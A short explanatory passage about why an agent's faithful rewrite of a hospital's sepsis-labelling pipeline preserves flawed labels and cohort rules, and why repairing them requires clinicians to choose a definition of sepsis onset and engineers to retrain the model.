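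A rewrite also leaves some faults in place. When engineers move a program to another language, the old program defines the correct behaviour, and they can check the new version by comparing the two programs' results on the same inputs. Suppose an agent rewrites the hospital's sepsis pipeline, whose label dates sepsis from the doctor's first order for a blood culture. A perfect rewrite reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. If the agent corrected the rule, the comparison would fail, and an engineer would probably ask for the old labels back. A cohort rule that leaves out patients with interrupted monitoring would probably be kept for the same reason.

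To repair a bad label, the hospital must decide what it wants to predict. An agent could quickly rebuild the data under each of the three definitions of sepsis onset, but clinicians would have to choose one, and engineers would have to retrain the model and set a new alert threshold. No rewrite can recover information the hospital never recorded, such as when a doctor could first read a result.
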